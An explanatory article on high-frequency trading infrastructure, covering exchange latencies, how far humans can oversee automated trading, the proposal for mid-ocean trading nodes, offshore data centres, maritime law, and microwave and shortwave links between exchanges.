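# High-frequency trading infrastructure and the limits of human oversight

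## How an automated trade is made and where a person can intervene

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading in which firms rely on very fast reactions, send many orders and hold positions briefly. It developed in the 2000s, after exchanges had replaced their trading floors with computers and a program could respond to a price change before any person noticed it. Firms now trade this way in shares, futures, options and currencies, most of them with their own money.

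A trading algorithm is a program that decides whether, when, at what price or in what size to send orders. People write the program, set its limits and watch it run, but nobody approves each order. Human oversight of such trading therefore means people's ability to understand what a trading system does, stop it in time, and answer for it afterwards. How much of that ability people have in practice depends on the machinery an order passes through and the latency at each stage. Latency is the delay between an event and a system's response to it, including the time signals spend travelling. It is measured in milliseconds (thousandths of a second), microseconds (µs, millionths) and nanoseconds (billionths). Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond.

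### The order book

For each product an exchange keeps an order book, the list of unfilled buy and sell orders, ranked by price and time. The matching engine, the exchange computer that pairs buy and sell orders, works from this list. Suppose the book for one share looks like this:

| Order | Price | Shares | Place in the queue at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell, firm E | €50.03 | 500 | first |
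| Sell, firm D | €50.02 | 150 | second |
| Sell, firm C | €50.02 | 100 | first |
| Buy, firm A | €50.00 | 200 | first |
| Buy, firm B | €50.00 | 300 | second |

A pension fund now sends an order to buy 300 shares at up to €50.03. The engine fills the order from the lowest-priced sellers first, taking 100 shares from C and 150 from D at €50.02, then 50 from E at €50.03. The fund pays €15,006.50, a little under €50.022 a share, and the lowest selling price in the book rises to €50.03. If the fund had wanted only 100 shares, C would have sold all of its shares and D none, although both asked the same price, because D's order arrived later, perhaps by a few nanoseconds.

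A market maker continuously offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the difference between the two prices. A firm quoting €50.00 and €50.02 in this book makes two cents on each share it buys at the lower price and sells at the higher. It can lose money when its quotes are out of date. If news lifts the value of the share to €50.10, another firm can profit by buying at €50.02, provided its order reaches the engine before the market maker's cancellation. Market makers and the firms trading against them therefore both pay for speed.

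### From market data to confirmation

Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange and the derivatives exchange Eurex, publishes unusually detailed timings for its trading system, T7. The table follows one futures order through that system. Most of the figures come from Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025). The wider range for the algorithm's reaction comes from *Nanosecond Microstructure* (Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp), which measured trading in Euro Stoxx 50 futures from January to August 2025.

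| Step | Approximate time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Market data travels to the firm and the order travels back | 2.8 µs | The fixed delay between the exchange's outgoing and incoming measuring points |
| The trading algorithm reacts and the order passes its checks | Under 0.05 to 0.33 µs on special chips; 4 to 6 µs in software | Everything beyond that fixed delay |
| The order moves through the exchange's gateway to the matching engine | 12 µs | Median, from network card to engine |
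| The engine processes the order | 3 µs | Worked out from a rate of about 300,000 orders a second in a burst |
| The firm receives confirmation | 7.5 µs after the public feed shows the trade | Median difference for futures trades |

The chips in the second row are field-programmable gate arrays, whose circuits engineers configure for a single task, such as comparing a price with a threshold. The fixed delay is 2,787 nanoseconds, and in the most active products about ten firms had total times below 2,830, which left at most 43 nanoseconds for each firm's own work. But the price and quantity in a market-data message can arrive as much as 100 nanoseconds after its first bit, so a firm this fast starts sending its order before it has read the message that prompted it. In this practice, which traders call speculative triggering, the firm reads the rest of the message while transmitting and redirects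 the partly sent order to a discard address if the message doesn't justify a trade. Eurex has offered such an address since July 2020.

Vendors' benchmarks show even shorter times, but they measure less. STAC, a company that tests trading technology, recorded a minimum of 13.9 nanoseconds on hardware from Exegy and AMD, measured from the last bit of data needed for a decision to the first bit of a simulated order. The test involves essentially no trading logic, as STAC (2020) explained when reporting an earlier result, so it gives a lower limit for the electronics alone.

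Before an order reaches the market, it must pass a pre-trade control, an automatic check such as a limit on price or size. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule makes brokers responsible for these checks, and Markets Media's *Assessing latency and trading speed* lists the rule among the factors that determine a firm's latency. Deutsche Börse's timing includes these checks, so at the fastest firms a check either fits into those 43 nanoseconds or took place earlier, on an order the firm had prepared in advance. A check made within that time can do little more than compare a number with a limit.

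An order may have to wait inside the exchange. In bursts, Deutsche Börse's T7 system can take in about 8 million messages a second at its network cards, but only about 500,000 a second reach the matching engine and about 300,000 go on to matching, so the rest queue. Deutsche Börse says that this makes orders take longer to place and to cancel. A firm that wants to withdraw from a violent market may therefore find its cancellations stuck behind everyone else's orders. The load is also growing, with T7 handling 1.25 billion requests on 7 April 2025, against a 2023 figure of 857 million, according to Deutsche Börse's *T7 Latency Performance Updates* (2025). Matching alone could run much faster. *The World's Fastest Matching Engine Algorithm* (2026) describes a method that processes 32 million messages a second on one processor core, but a live exchange must also store each order and publish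 the result.

The first confirmation is provisional because the engine holds orders in memory and replies before the permanent record exists. Deutsche Börse therefore advises firms to check these fast replies against a slower stream of trade notices.

Other exchanges publish less, and they measure different parts of the path. For the last quarter of 2024, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) reported a median "gateway latency" of 33 µs on its faster message format. One message in a hundred took more than 88 µs, and one in a thousand took more than 296 µs. On the older format, one in a thousand took more than 1,590 µs.

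### Co-location and access through a broker

Only firms that use co-location, which means renting server space in the same data centre as the exchange's matching engine, can reach these times. Brokers began using it for the Frankfurt markets around 2006, according to Deutsche Börse's *25 Years of IPO*. A co-located connection to T7 takes about 2 µs each way, while other networks take at least 50 µs. The exchange matches cable lengths inside the building so that no two connections differ by more than 35 centimetres, or 1.75 nanoseconds.

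A firm trading from even a short distance outside an exchange's data centre can be beaten to a trade by firms inside it. Johan Sandblom of the broker Lime Trading told Markets Media that an order takes a couple of hundred microseconds to travel the roughly 20 miles between the exchange data centres in Secaucus and Carteret, New Jersey. Over longer routes, firms also use radio links, because signals travel faster through air than through glass fibre.

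Many traders are not members of the exchange. Direct electronic access lets them send orders under a broker's membership, either through the broker's own systems or straight to the exchange, subject to limits the broker has set. The broker is responsible for these orders even though it did not choose them and may never have seen the program that generated them. Another firm, the clearing member, guarantees payment if the trader fails. Deutsche Börse's *Initiatives & Releases* describes a new feed for its share markets, part of the 2026 programme, that lets clearing members follow all of their traders' order-book activity in real time. The feed carries copies of orders, so clearing members can use it to monitor trading but need a separate control to block an order.

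### How much trading is high-frequency

Japan has some of the clearest official figures, because its law requires high-speed traders to register with the Financial Services Agency (FSA). The FSA's *Trends in High-Speed Trading* (2025) counted 55 of them at the end of June 2025. From January 2024 to that date, they accounted for 32 to 37% of the monthly value of trading in Tokyo-listed shares, but for about 75% of new orders and 85% of cancellations. On the Osaka Exchange, which trades futures and options, their share of value ranged from 33 to 52% and their share of new orders was about 99%. The gap between their share of orders and their share of value is wider in Osaka partly because about 85% of their orders there are filled as far as possible at once and any remainder is cancelled.

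Estimates of high-frequency trading also depend on who counts as a high-frequency trader. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets supervisor, applied two definitions to the same data, which covered 100 stocks from nine countries in May 2013 (Flanagan, 2014, *Esma Struggles to Define HFT*). One definition picked out firms that specialise in such trading. The other looked at behaviour stock by stock, so it included investment banks that trade fast in some shares and slowly in others. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* reported that high-frequency trading made up 24% of value traded and 58% of orders under the first definition, and 43% and 76% under the second. These levels are out of date, but the gap still shows how much the choice of definition can change the estimate.

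Comparisons between markets need the same caution. Global Trading's *Japanese buyside traders seek defence against HFT* compares the FSA's 35% for Tokyo with 17% for Eurex, but the Eurex number is the magazine's own estimate and isn't based on a legal register. Taibi and colleagues sort Eurex activity by reaction time and use "HFT" only for reactions between 1 and 10 µs. Their "ultra-fast" group, which reacts in under 1 µs, was about six times as active, so their "HFT" share leaves out roughly six sevenths of the fast trading. They also treat every message as a response to the latest trade, so a fast firm that changes its quote for some other reason can be classed as slow.

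### What a person can do in that time

*Synchronicity, Instant Messaging and Performance among Financial Traders* (2011) compared the timing of trades within one firm in one-second windows, partly because people react in less than a second, and found that the firm's traders tended to trade on that timescale. People take roughly a quarter of a second to react in the simplest laboratory task, pressing a button when a light comes on.

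In the quarter of a second a person takes to react, a system sending 1,000 orders a second issues 250 orders. Responding to a real incident takes longer, because the person has to read an alert, decide whether it is genuine and find the right control. If that takes ten seconds, the system has sent 10,000 orders, and after a minute 60,000. The assumed rate is not extreme. T7 accepts up to 250 transactions a second on its fastest type of session, so four sessions are enough to reach it, and one Eurex product received 16,000 requests a second at its peak in April 2025. The fastest firms take 2.83 µs to turn market data into an order, and a quarter of a second is about 88,000 times as long.

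A person therefore cannot veto individual orders and can only control the system as a whole, before, during or after trading.

Before trading, people choose the program's design, test it and set its limits. They exercise most of their control at this stage, since any safeguard that has to work within microseconds must already be in place when trading starts. Markets Media's *ESMA Issues Supervisory Briefing On Algo Trading* (2026) reports that ESMA's February 2026 guidance on algorithmic trading concentrated on areas where national supervisors had diverged, including pre-trade controls, testing and the outsourcing of trading systems. Exchanges also set limits. T7, for example, rejects messages above a session's permitted rate and disconnects the fastest type of session after more than 750 rejections in a row. A runaway program sending 1,000 orders a second through one such session would be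 disconnected after about a second, but one sending 200 bad orders a second would not trigger that limit.

During trading, staff watch totals such as positions, losses and message counts, and they can use a kill switch, which cancels the firm's open orders and blocks new ones. European and British rules require firms to have one. An exchange can also pause all trading in a product, usually through a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading automatically when a price moves too far too fast. Neither tool reverses trades already made, and a kill switch can't act until a person or an alarm triggers it, so any delay in noticing a problem also delays the switch.

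Afterwards, investigators work from the audit trail, a time-stamped record of orders, changes, cancellations and trades. The data can be very precise. Deutsche Börse, for example, captures every packet on its order-entry network at three places, with clocks accurate to a nanosecond. These records show what arrived and in what order, but to learn why a program sent an order, an investigator also needs the firm's code, its settings and the people who wrote them. A court or regulator needs that explanation before it can decide whether the trading firm, its broker or the exchange should pay.

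### Why outsiders and owners struggle to understand the systems

Part of the difficulty is that firms keep their code secret, because their income depends on it and rivals would copy it. Researchers can use exchange data to measure how fast a firm reacts, but they have to guess the rule behind the reaction.

Mosaic Finance, a specialist trading firm in Paris, and the exchange Eurex could not agree on what other firms had been sending to Eurex's systems, even though Eurex keeps records timed to the nanosecond. Mosaic claimed that market participants had lost €75 million because Eurex let rivals flood those systems with corrupted network messages ahead of market data, an aggressive form of speculative triggering. Eurex denied it. The lawsuit failed on procedural grounds, and Mosaic took its complaint to ESMA, according to Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages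 as HFT dispute escalates*. Eurex then told clients that from April 2026 it would police its network by counting data packets instead of Ethernet frames, the outer envelopes that carry them. Traders quoted in Global Trading's *Eurex's frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* believe this ends the practice, though Eurex maintains it never existed.

Inspecting a trading program's code would not fully show how it will behave, because even its owner may be unable to predict that. Tests cover only the situations that someone thought of. Even a program with a few simple rules can misbehave when a message arrives late, or when it treats a provisional confirmation as final and trades on a position it does not hold. Systems that learn their rules from data are even harder to predict.

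Even firms that understood their own programs perfectly would still be affected by how those programs interact with others. Each program responds to prices that other programs have just changed, and no one sees all of this activity. A trading firm sees its own orders and the public feed. A broker sees its clients' orders, and an exchange sees every order on its own books but not the code behind them or what the same firms are doing elsewhere. In April 2025, the month of T7's 1.25 billion requests, the FSA also recorded a jump in orders and trades in Tokyo. A firm active in both markets would have left part of its trading record in each, under a different regulator.

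## The proposal for trading hubs in the ocean

A firm that trades on two distant exchanges has to decide where to put the program that coordinates its orders. If the program runs beside one exchange, prices from the other arrive late. *Relativistic statistical arbitrage* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2010) proposes running it at a point between the two, which for many pairs of exchanges is in the ocean. There is no good evidence that anyone has built such a hub. A hub at sea would still be subject to the law of the countries where it traded.

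### How the model works

Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Statistical arbitrage is a looser version, in which a trader bets that two prices that usually stay close will converge again. In the simplest case, a company's shares trade in two cities, and a share might cost $100.05 in New York and the equivalent of $99.95 in London. A trader sells in New York, buys in London and closes both positions once the prices meet, making 10 cents a share before costs.

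The model treats each price as a deviation from a common level, measured on a logarithmic scale. For the price x on the first exchange, the change over a very short time dt is

dx = −a_x · x · dt + σ_x · dV

The first term pulls the price back towards the common level at speed a_x. The second term adds random shocks, dV, whose size depends on the volatility σ_x. The price y on the other exchange follows the same kind of equation with its own speed, a_y.

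The paper places a computer, which it calls a node, between exchanges x and y. Light takes time T to travel from one exchange to the other and time d to travel from x to the node. The price at x is d old when it reaches the node, and the node's order takes another d to get back, so the price is 2d old when the order arrives. On average, a deviation shrinks in that time to e^(−2·a_x·d) of its size. At y, the price is 2(T − d) old when the order arrives. Moving the node towards x therefore gives it newer information about x but older information about y. The best position gives the widest expected gap between the two prices when the orders arrive.

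The full solution has one term for the speeds of reversion and another for what the two prices are doing at that moment. If both prices are fluctuating rapidly, by similar amounts and in opposite directions, the second term disappears and leaves

delay from exchange x = total delay × a_y / (a_x + a_y)

Light needs about 18.6 milliseconds (ms) to cover the shortest route between New York and London, which gives these positions:

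| Speeds of reversion | Delay from New York | Delay from London | Distance from New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9.3 ms | 9.3 ms | 2,790 km |
| New York twice as fast | 6.2 ms | 12.4 ms | 1,860 km |
| London twice as fast | 12.4 ms | 6.2 ms | 3,720 km |

The node belongs nearer the exchange where deviations disappear sooner. If that exchange is in New York, the node should be about as far from it as St John's, Newfoundland, so it could be in a building on land. The other two positions are in the open Atlantic.

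These positions are less exact than they look. Wissner-Gross and Freer cite half-lives of one to five days for price gaps between cross-listed shares. A gap with a half-life of one day shrinks by about one part in seven million in 18.6 ms, so the speeds of reversion have almost no effect on the profit. The term that the simplified formula leaves out has a far larger effect. If the two prices only drifted back together at equal speeds, the midpoint would be the worst position on the line, though by a tiny margin.

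The case for a midpoint therefore depends on sharp, brief price movements. For the type of movement the paper analyses, the shortest useful interval between movements is about 300 ms for exchanges on opposite sides of the Earth, 80 ms for New York and London, and 5 ms for London and Paris. In the paper's analysis of momentary price behaviour, every point on the line between two exchanges is potentially profitable.

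### The map of 52 exchanges

Wissner-Gross and Freer used the simplified formula to plot the best position for each of the 1,326 possible pairs of 52 major exchanges. They assumed that prices at each exchange revert at a speed proportional to its turnover velocity, which is the value of trading relative to the value of the shares listed there. Each exchange therefore has one speed for all its shares. They took the turnover figures for 2008 from the World Federation of Exchanges and did not measure the speed of reversion itself. They also assumed that signals travel at the speed of light along the shortest route over the Earth's surface.

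Many of the points fall in the ocean or in places with few network connections. Science News gave an empty lot in Uzbekistan and a barge off southern Chile as examples. A point is useful only if fast links reach it, and real cables and radio links seldom follow the shortest route. The inventors' US patent accounts for this by calculating a server's location partly from the properties of the communication link. The MIT Technology Licensing Office offers the patent for licence in *Relativistic Statistical Arbitrage*.

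The paper also analyses a chain of nodes that have become trading centres themselves. Traders at each one push the local price towards the average of its two neighbours' prices, which they see after a short delay. A price change then spreads along the chain somewhat as heat spreads along a metal bar. Slow changes travel at far below the speed of light, and fast ones die out before they reach the next centre. This mathematical result leaves out the model's random shocks. It also applies only to prices that pass from neighbour to neighbour, so a firm with a direct link could still send the original price past the whole chain.

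### Two computers could do the node's job

If prices in New York and London jump apart at noon, a node at the midpoint detects both jumps 9.3 ms later, and its orders reach the two exchanges 18.6 ms after noon. A computer beside either exchange detects the local jump at once and the distant jump 18.6 ms after noon, just when the node's order would arrive. If the computers at both exchanges follow a rule agreed in advance, they can make the same pair of trades at the same moment as the node, with fresher local prices.

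The Kurzweil Library's *When The Speed Of Light Is Too Slow* (2010) explained that a mid-Atlantic computer could act on prices from both America and England sooner than a single computer in either country. But a firm that trades fast enough to want a mid-Atlantic computer can afford to place computers at both exchanges. Wissner-Gross and Freer concede that these two computers could together imitate any strategy set in advance for the one in the middle.

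They reply that a real node would be easier to audit. A trader using two computers may hold a large bought position in one city and an equally large sold position in the other. The risks roughly cancel, but neither exchange can confirm this in real time, so each may demand a large deposit against losses. With a node, a trusted agency there could check that both orders had gone out and send each exchange a signed certificate confirming this. The exchanges could then safely ask for smaller deposits. A trader with two computers could instead publish the whole strategy beforehand, but could then no longer adapt it to events.

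The paper presents ocean nodes as a way to make trading easier to check, though critics later described them as doing the opposite. The advantage is small. News of a London trade reaches New York in 18.6 ms anyway, so the certificate removes only 18.6 ms of uncertainty, and clearing houses generally set deposits over much longer periods. The scheme would also need an agency willing to work in mid-ocean and exchanges willing to trust it, and the paper doesn't name any.

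A certificate that an order has gone out doesn't prove that a trade will follow. The paper proposes using orders that are sure to be filled, such as market orders, which accept whatever price is available. But a circuit breaker can halt trading in New York while the orders are in flight. The midpoint node would learn of the halt 9.3 ms later, and orders it had already sent to London would keep arriving for another 9.3 ms. At 1,000 pairs a second, about 19 London orders would have no matching trade in New York, even though their certificates were all accurate when the agency signed them.

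The audit would also cover very little of what human oversight requires. It would confirm that two orders offset each other, but not show why the program sent them or whether it was working properly. In Inside Science's *Relativistic Trading* (2010), Wissner-Gross compared the nodes to the reflex that pulls a finger off a hot burner, in which the spinal cord acts and the signal reaches the brain later. Head office would correspond to the brain, and programs beside an exchange already work this way. The node's distance would add little to the time a person needs to stop it, since a message from London would arrive in 9.3 ms. A failed link would be more serious, because if head office lost contact while the node could still reach the exchanges, only a kill switch at the broker or the exchange could stop the node's trading.

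Investigators would also struggle to establish the order of trades made so far apart. As GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Space-Time Trading* (2016) notes, events on distant exchanges can happen so close together in time that they have no unambiguous order. Synchronised clocks can still timestamp each trade. But if a New York trade and a London trade happen less than 18.6 ms apart, neither can have been a response to the other, and a trader in each city will have seen the local one first. A node's audit trail would add a third record, showing the order in which news of the trades reached the node, but the orders seen in New York and London would still be correct.

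Jonathan Brogaard, then a researcher on high-frequency trading at Northwestern University, told Inside Science that the network would help prices in different places converge faster. This benefit does not depend on auditing, but pairs of co-located computers could provide much of it, and the paper does not use trading data to test whether a node would do better.

### The claim about oil platforms

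In August 2012, Themis Trading, a US brokerage and prominent critic of high-frequency trading, published a blog post titled *HFT’s Locating Their Servers Now In The Middle Of The Ocean?* It reported that Wissner-Gross had said in a talk that traders were already taking over old oil platforms in the Pacific and installing servers on them. The post does not name a platform, an operator or a licence, and no other report that does so has come to light.

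The Seasteading Institute, which promotes permanent settlements at sea, hosted the talk at its San Francisco conference of 31 May to 2 June 2012 and listed it as "Liquidity on the High Seas: Financial Seasteading". Hencken (2012), the institute's senior director, summarised it for supporters as an "idea of a mid-Atlantic financial hub" and did not mention any platforms in use. A working example would have helped the institute show that businesses could operate at sea. *Seasteading Conference 2012* (2012), an attendee's blog post, covers algae farming, a donated gambling ship and a planned floating office for technology companies, but not trading servers.

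The inventors' statements suggest that early users would have stayed on land. In November 2010 Wissner-Gross told The Kurzweil Library that firms could use the method without new hardware, by moving programs to existing computers in better places. In 2011 he told BBC News, in *Stock trades to exploit speed of light, says researcher*, that he was helping firms work out which shares they were best placed to trade from their existing buildings, which did not require a floating data centre. He also suggested Nova Scotia as a substitute for the mid-Atlantic. A Korean blog post, *Seasteading와 Pop-up Cololocation*, quotes a report that the two men expected traders to put servers in shipping containers along network routes, which is again a forecast.

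Geography also counts against the claim, because oil platforms stand mostly in shallower water near coasts, and few could be close to the mid-ocean points on the map. A firm might have run a small trial without announcing it, but a platform needs an owner, power, a network link and government permission, so it would be hard to hide completely. So far, the claim is an unconfirmed remark reported second-hand.

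A technology company called Options announced a remote data centre for traders as an April Fool's joke. WatersTechnology's *Opening Cross* said the announcement seemed authentic and cited the 2010 paper as one of the real proposals it resembled.

### Data centres that companies are putting at sea

Companies have since put computers in the sea for AI rather than trading. AI needs a lot of electricity and cooling, and data centres on land face local opposition over their use of power and water, as TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* reported in November 2026. Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers* describes three of the main projects. Haberler's *Panthalassa'nın dalga enerjili yüzen veri merkezi Ocean 3 Pasifik'e açılacak* (2026) gives more recent details about one of them, by the American company Panthalassa.

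| | Shanghai (HiCloud) | Panthalassa Ocean-3 | Aikido AO60DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Sealed modules about 35 m under water | Self-propelled floating unit, 52 m long | Floating wind platform with computers in its structure |
| Purpose | Labelling data and developing language models | Running AI models | AI computing |
| Power | Offshore wind, for a stated capacity of 24 megawatts (MW) | Waves | A 15–18 MW wind turbine and batteries, for 10–12 MW of computing |
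| Network link | Submarine cable to shore | Low-orbit satellites | Not reported |
| Status | Full commercial operation since May 2026 | Final checks in December 2026, service due in 2027 | Small trial planned in Norway for 2026, commercial unit off Britain for 2028 |

None of the three is meant for trading, and their locations would not suit it. The Shanghai modules are close to the coast, so a trading program there would gain nothing over one on land. Panthalassa chooses sites for their waves. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Compute on the High Seas* (2026), the company's units are meant to work hundreds of miles from any coast, and the strongest and steadiest waves are in the far south of the Pacific, far from the main routes between exchanges.

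The networks do not suit fast trading either. Panthalassa takes in a request, runs a model on board and sends the answer back by satellite. A user waiting for a chatbot will hardly notice a short extra delay, but a high-frequency trader would lose the trade. Satellite links over oceans do interest traders, and *60 ms cross-continent*, a discussion among network engineers, mentions such links as a possible use of SpaceX's Starlink system. One contributor objected that it is much easier to co-locate at the exchange and run the algorithms there.

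Microsoft's Project Natick showed that servers can run on the seabed. Sealed in a vessel, they failed at one eighth the rate of a comparison group on land, but Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that the project was no longer active. Data Center Frontier notes that sealed modules are hard to service and upgrade, which would be a particular handicap for trading firms that compete by replacing their hardware.

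*Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) lists larger projects planned by Samsung and others, from 30 MW barges to 200 MW concepts, all for AI. If the companies build them, power and computing will be more widely available at sea, and a trading firm could rent space instead of building its own platform. The firm would still need a fast link to two exchanges and a reason to prefer a node at sea to two computers on land.

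### Which laws would reach a hub at sea

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea divides the ocean into zones. Up to 12 nautical miles (22 km) from the coast, the coastal state's law applies much as it does on land. From there to 200 nautical miles (370 km), the coastal state has exclusive jurisdiction over artificial islands and over installations used for economic purposes. A converted oil platform would normally be in one of these two zones and would need the coastal state's permission to operate.

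The midpoint between New York and London is about 1,000 km from Newfoundland, on the high seas, where no state has territory. A ship there is mainly under the jurisdiction of its flag state, the country where it is registered. CIMSEC's *Who Would Benefit Most from Seasteading?* explains that a vessel must fly an existing state's flag to operate legally and without undue interference, and that man-made structures do not acquire territorial waters. A hub's owners could not declare it a country and write their own rules. Their home states could also keep regulating them as citizens or companies.

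Much remains uncertain, including when a stationary floating platform counts as a ship rather than an installation. Abrahamian's *Seasteading* (2013) reported that a lawyer at the 2012 conference warned that no one could know how existing countries would react to settlements at sea. The same questions will soon arise for AI because, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект на воді. У Тихому океані розгорнуть мережу плавучих дата-центрів* (2026), Panthalassa plans to work in international waters.

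For a trading node, though, the law of the sea would matter less than the law on land. Its orders take effect only when they reach an exchange, and the firm can send them there only through its own membership or a broker's. In the United States, a broker must run pre-trade controls on a client's orders no matter where the client's computer is. The exchange can enforce its own rules by cutting the connection. The trader's money and shares also remain with brokers and clearing firms on land, where a court can freeze them. The cable or radio station that links the node to the exchange generally needs a licence where it comes ashore.

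Regulators would find it harder to investigate the node than to block it. Inspectors can visit a data centre in New Jersey under American law, but on the high seas they would generally need the flag state's consent to board. A flag state with no financial market might have little interest in examining a trading program or little ability to do so. If the only copies of the code and logs were on board, an investigator on land would have the orders but no explanation for them. A broker or exchange could prevent this by requiring copies on land as a condition of access.

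These controls all depend on the trade taking place on land. In the paper's chain of trading centres, the nodes would match orders among themselves, so no exchange on land could reject an order, halt trading or keep the record. The customers' governments could act against the firms and brokers that used such a market, but they would need the flag state's help to control the market itself. Cryptocurrency exchanges legally based outside their customers' countries already create a similar difficulty, even though their computers are on land.

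## The cables and radio links that carry trading signals over long distances

Firms that trade between distant exchanges send prices and orders through fibre-optic cables and, where they can, by radio, which is faster. Since about 2010, radio has replaced cable for the most urgent signals between Chicago and New Jersey. Trading firms also use shortwave radio to send market data across the Atlantic under experimental US licences, and they requested permanent ones in 2023.

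### Why radio is faster than glass

Light entering glass makes the electrons in it oscillate, and the electrons give off light of their own, slightly delayed. The waves combine into one that moves forward more slowly than light in empty space. The refractive index, n, measures the effect:

speed in a material = speed in empty space / n

For the glass in long-distance cables n is about 1.468, and for air it is about 1.0003. Light therefore travels at about 204,200 km a second in a cable, roughly two thirds of the 299,700 km a second that light and radio waves reach in air. These speeds give the shortest possible one-way times:

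| Route | Shortest distance | Through air | Through glass | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, near Chicago, to Carteret, New Jersey | 1,180 km | 3.94 ms | 5.78 ms | 1.84 ms |
| New York to London | 5,580 km | 18.62 ms | 27.33 ms | 8.71 ms |

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which trades futures, has its matching engine in Aurora, and the Nasdaq share exchange has its own in Carteret. The sociologist MacKenzie (2014) reports in *Be grateful for drizzle* that news affecting US shares as a whole almost always shows up first in CME's share-index futures and a fraction of a second later in the shares. A market maker in New Jersey that receives news from Aurora 1.84 ms after its rivals quotes out-of-date prices during that time.

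### From Chicago to New Jersey

Older cables between Chicago and the New York area tended to follow railway lines. In 2010 Spread Networks opened a straighter one through the mountains of Pennsylvania, at a reported cost of about $300 million. It was about 1,330 km long and carried a signal one way in about 6.7 ms. Even a perfectly straight cable would have been less than a millisecond faster.

Microwave links were soon much faster than the Spread Networks cable. They pass a signal between dishes on a chain of towers, each in sight of the next, and the fastest links take about 4 ms. In 2017 the network company Zayo agreed to buy Spread Networks for $127 million, less than half of what the cable had reportedly cost.

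MacKenzie (2019), in *Just how fast?*, counted 17 microwave links built between Aurora and New Jersey since 2010, but only three firms' links were still competitive. Those links kept close to the shortest line, where space on towers had run out by 2014. Microwave carries much less data than fibre, so firms have to strip the market feed down to what their programs need. Gales can also knock dishes out of alignment, but users told MacKenzie that a good link works well over 99% of the time.

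Once the towers were in place, firms competed over the last few hundred metres. CME did not let the microwave firms put dishes on the roof of its data centre, so signals travelled by cable to and from the nearest towers, which delayed them by up to a microsecond. An affiliate of the trading firm Jump paid $14 million for a field across the road and put antennas there. Its two competitors then built their own antennas nearby. By late 2018 a tower just over 100 metres tall stood inside the data centre's grounds, closer than any of these antennas.

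Millimetre waves and lasers carry signals on the shorter routes between data centres within New Jersey. Millimetre waves carry more data than microwaves but tend to fail in heavy rain, while fog stops lasers, so the Chicago firm Anova combined the two. According to MacKenzie, a signal on a millimetre-wave link from the BATS exchange in Weehawken to Nasdaq in Carteret took around 105 µs in 2014, and the link cost each user $7,500 a month.

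The effort to save microseconds also affected safety checks inside trading firms. A former trader told MacKenzie that his firm had removed an automatic check on growing positions as part of "a war on latency". A colleague then swapped a plus and a minus sign in a program, which began doubling its positions repeatedly. He took 52 seconds to notice and stop it, by which time the firm had lost $3 million. His manager calculated that another 20 seconds would have bankrupted the firm. This is a single anonymous account of a firm giving up oversight for speed.

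### Across the Atlantic

Microwave towers cannot cross an ocean. Engineers have proposed mounting dishes on balloons, ships, helicopters or drones, but MacKenzie found in 2019 that nobody had adopted any of these ideas, so the fast transatlantic route was still a cable.

Hibernia Networks planned that cable for traders. In 2014, MacKenzie described the project as in trouble because US officials had security concerns about one of the partners, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Laying a transatlantic cable could cost more than $300 million, and this one was expected to save 2.6 ms one way over its fastest predecessor. Hibernia changed supplier and opened the cable in September 2015. It runs from Halifax in Nova Scotia to Brean on the Bristol Channel, and with its land connections it carried a signal between New York and London in about 29.5 ms. That is only about 2 ms above the minimum for glass,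 so a straighter cable could save very little time.

Shortwave radio can carry a signal from New York to London about 10 ms faster than the cable. A transmitter aims radio waves at the ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere that bends them back to the ground far beyond the horizon. If the signal makes two such bounces at a height of 300 km, it travels about 5,820 km and arrives in 19.4 ms. The path needs one transmitting site and one receiving site. A geostationary satellite would be too slow, since the trip up and down takes about 240 ms.

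The drawback is capacity. The most data a radio channel can carry is

C = B · log₂(1 + S/N)

where C is in bits a second, B is the width of the channel in hertz and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The table assumes a signal ten times as strong as the noise and a message of 100 bits, enough for a few price changes.

| Channel width | Most data a second | Time to send 100 bits |
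|---|---|---|
| 2.8 kHz (a voice channel) | 9,700 bits | 10.3 ms |
| 10 kHz | 34,600 bits | 2.9 ms |
| 50 kHz | 173,000 bits | 0.6 ms |

Sending the message over a radio voice channel uses up all the time that radio saves over cable. A 50 kHz channel preserves most of that time, but it also lets in about 18 times as much noise, so the transmitter needs about 18 times the power to keep the signal equally clear. Even then, a message of about 1,700 bits, or some 200 letters of text, would arrive no sooner than by cable. Traders can accept this limit because, as MacKenzie points out, reporting that a futures price has gone up or down takes very few bits.

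Shortwave is also unreliable. The ionosphere changes with the hour, the season and the roughly 11-year sunspot cycle, so a frequency that works at noon may fail at night. Skywave Networks, which sells shortwave links, advertises availability of over 90%. A link that works 90% of the time is down for an average of 2.4 hours a day, so a firm also needs a cable and a trading program that can keep working when the shortwave signal drops out. The program may also have to decide whether to act on a faint or damaged message before confirmation arrives by cable about 10 ms later.

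MacKenzie doubted in 2019 that direct shortwave links to Asia would ever be feasible. A 2020 filing with the US radio regulator, Shortwave Solutions' *Second Informal Objection and Reply to Opposition*, described the Israeli company Raft Technologies as already providing fast data links from the United States to Tokyo, London and Frankfurt. The filing has no information on how well the Tokyo link worked.

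### The petition for permanent licences

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses private radio use in the United States. On 28 April 2023, the Shortwave Modernization Coalition (2023) asked it to begin changing its rules so that businesses could send data over long distances on frequencies between 2 and 25 MHz. The coalition's seven members are the trading firms DRW, IMC, Jump, Optiver, Tower Research and Virtu, and a joint venture between Jump and Virtu. They asked to use transmitters of up to 20 kilowatts and channels up to 50 kHz wide. They would share the frequencies with other users and said they would avoid those reserved for amateurs, ships and aircraft.

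The petition's economic argument is that market makers who get news from abroad sooner can keep prices in line across markets and quote buying and selling prices closer together. The argument rests on general reasoning, and the petition does not measure the effect.

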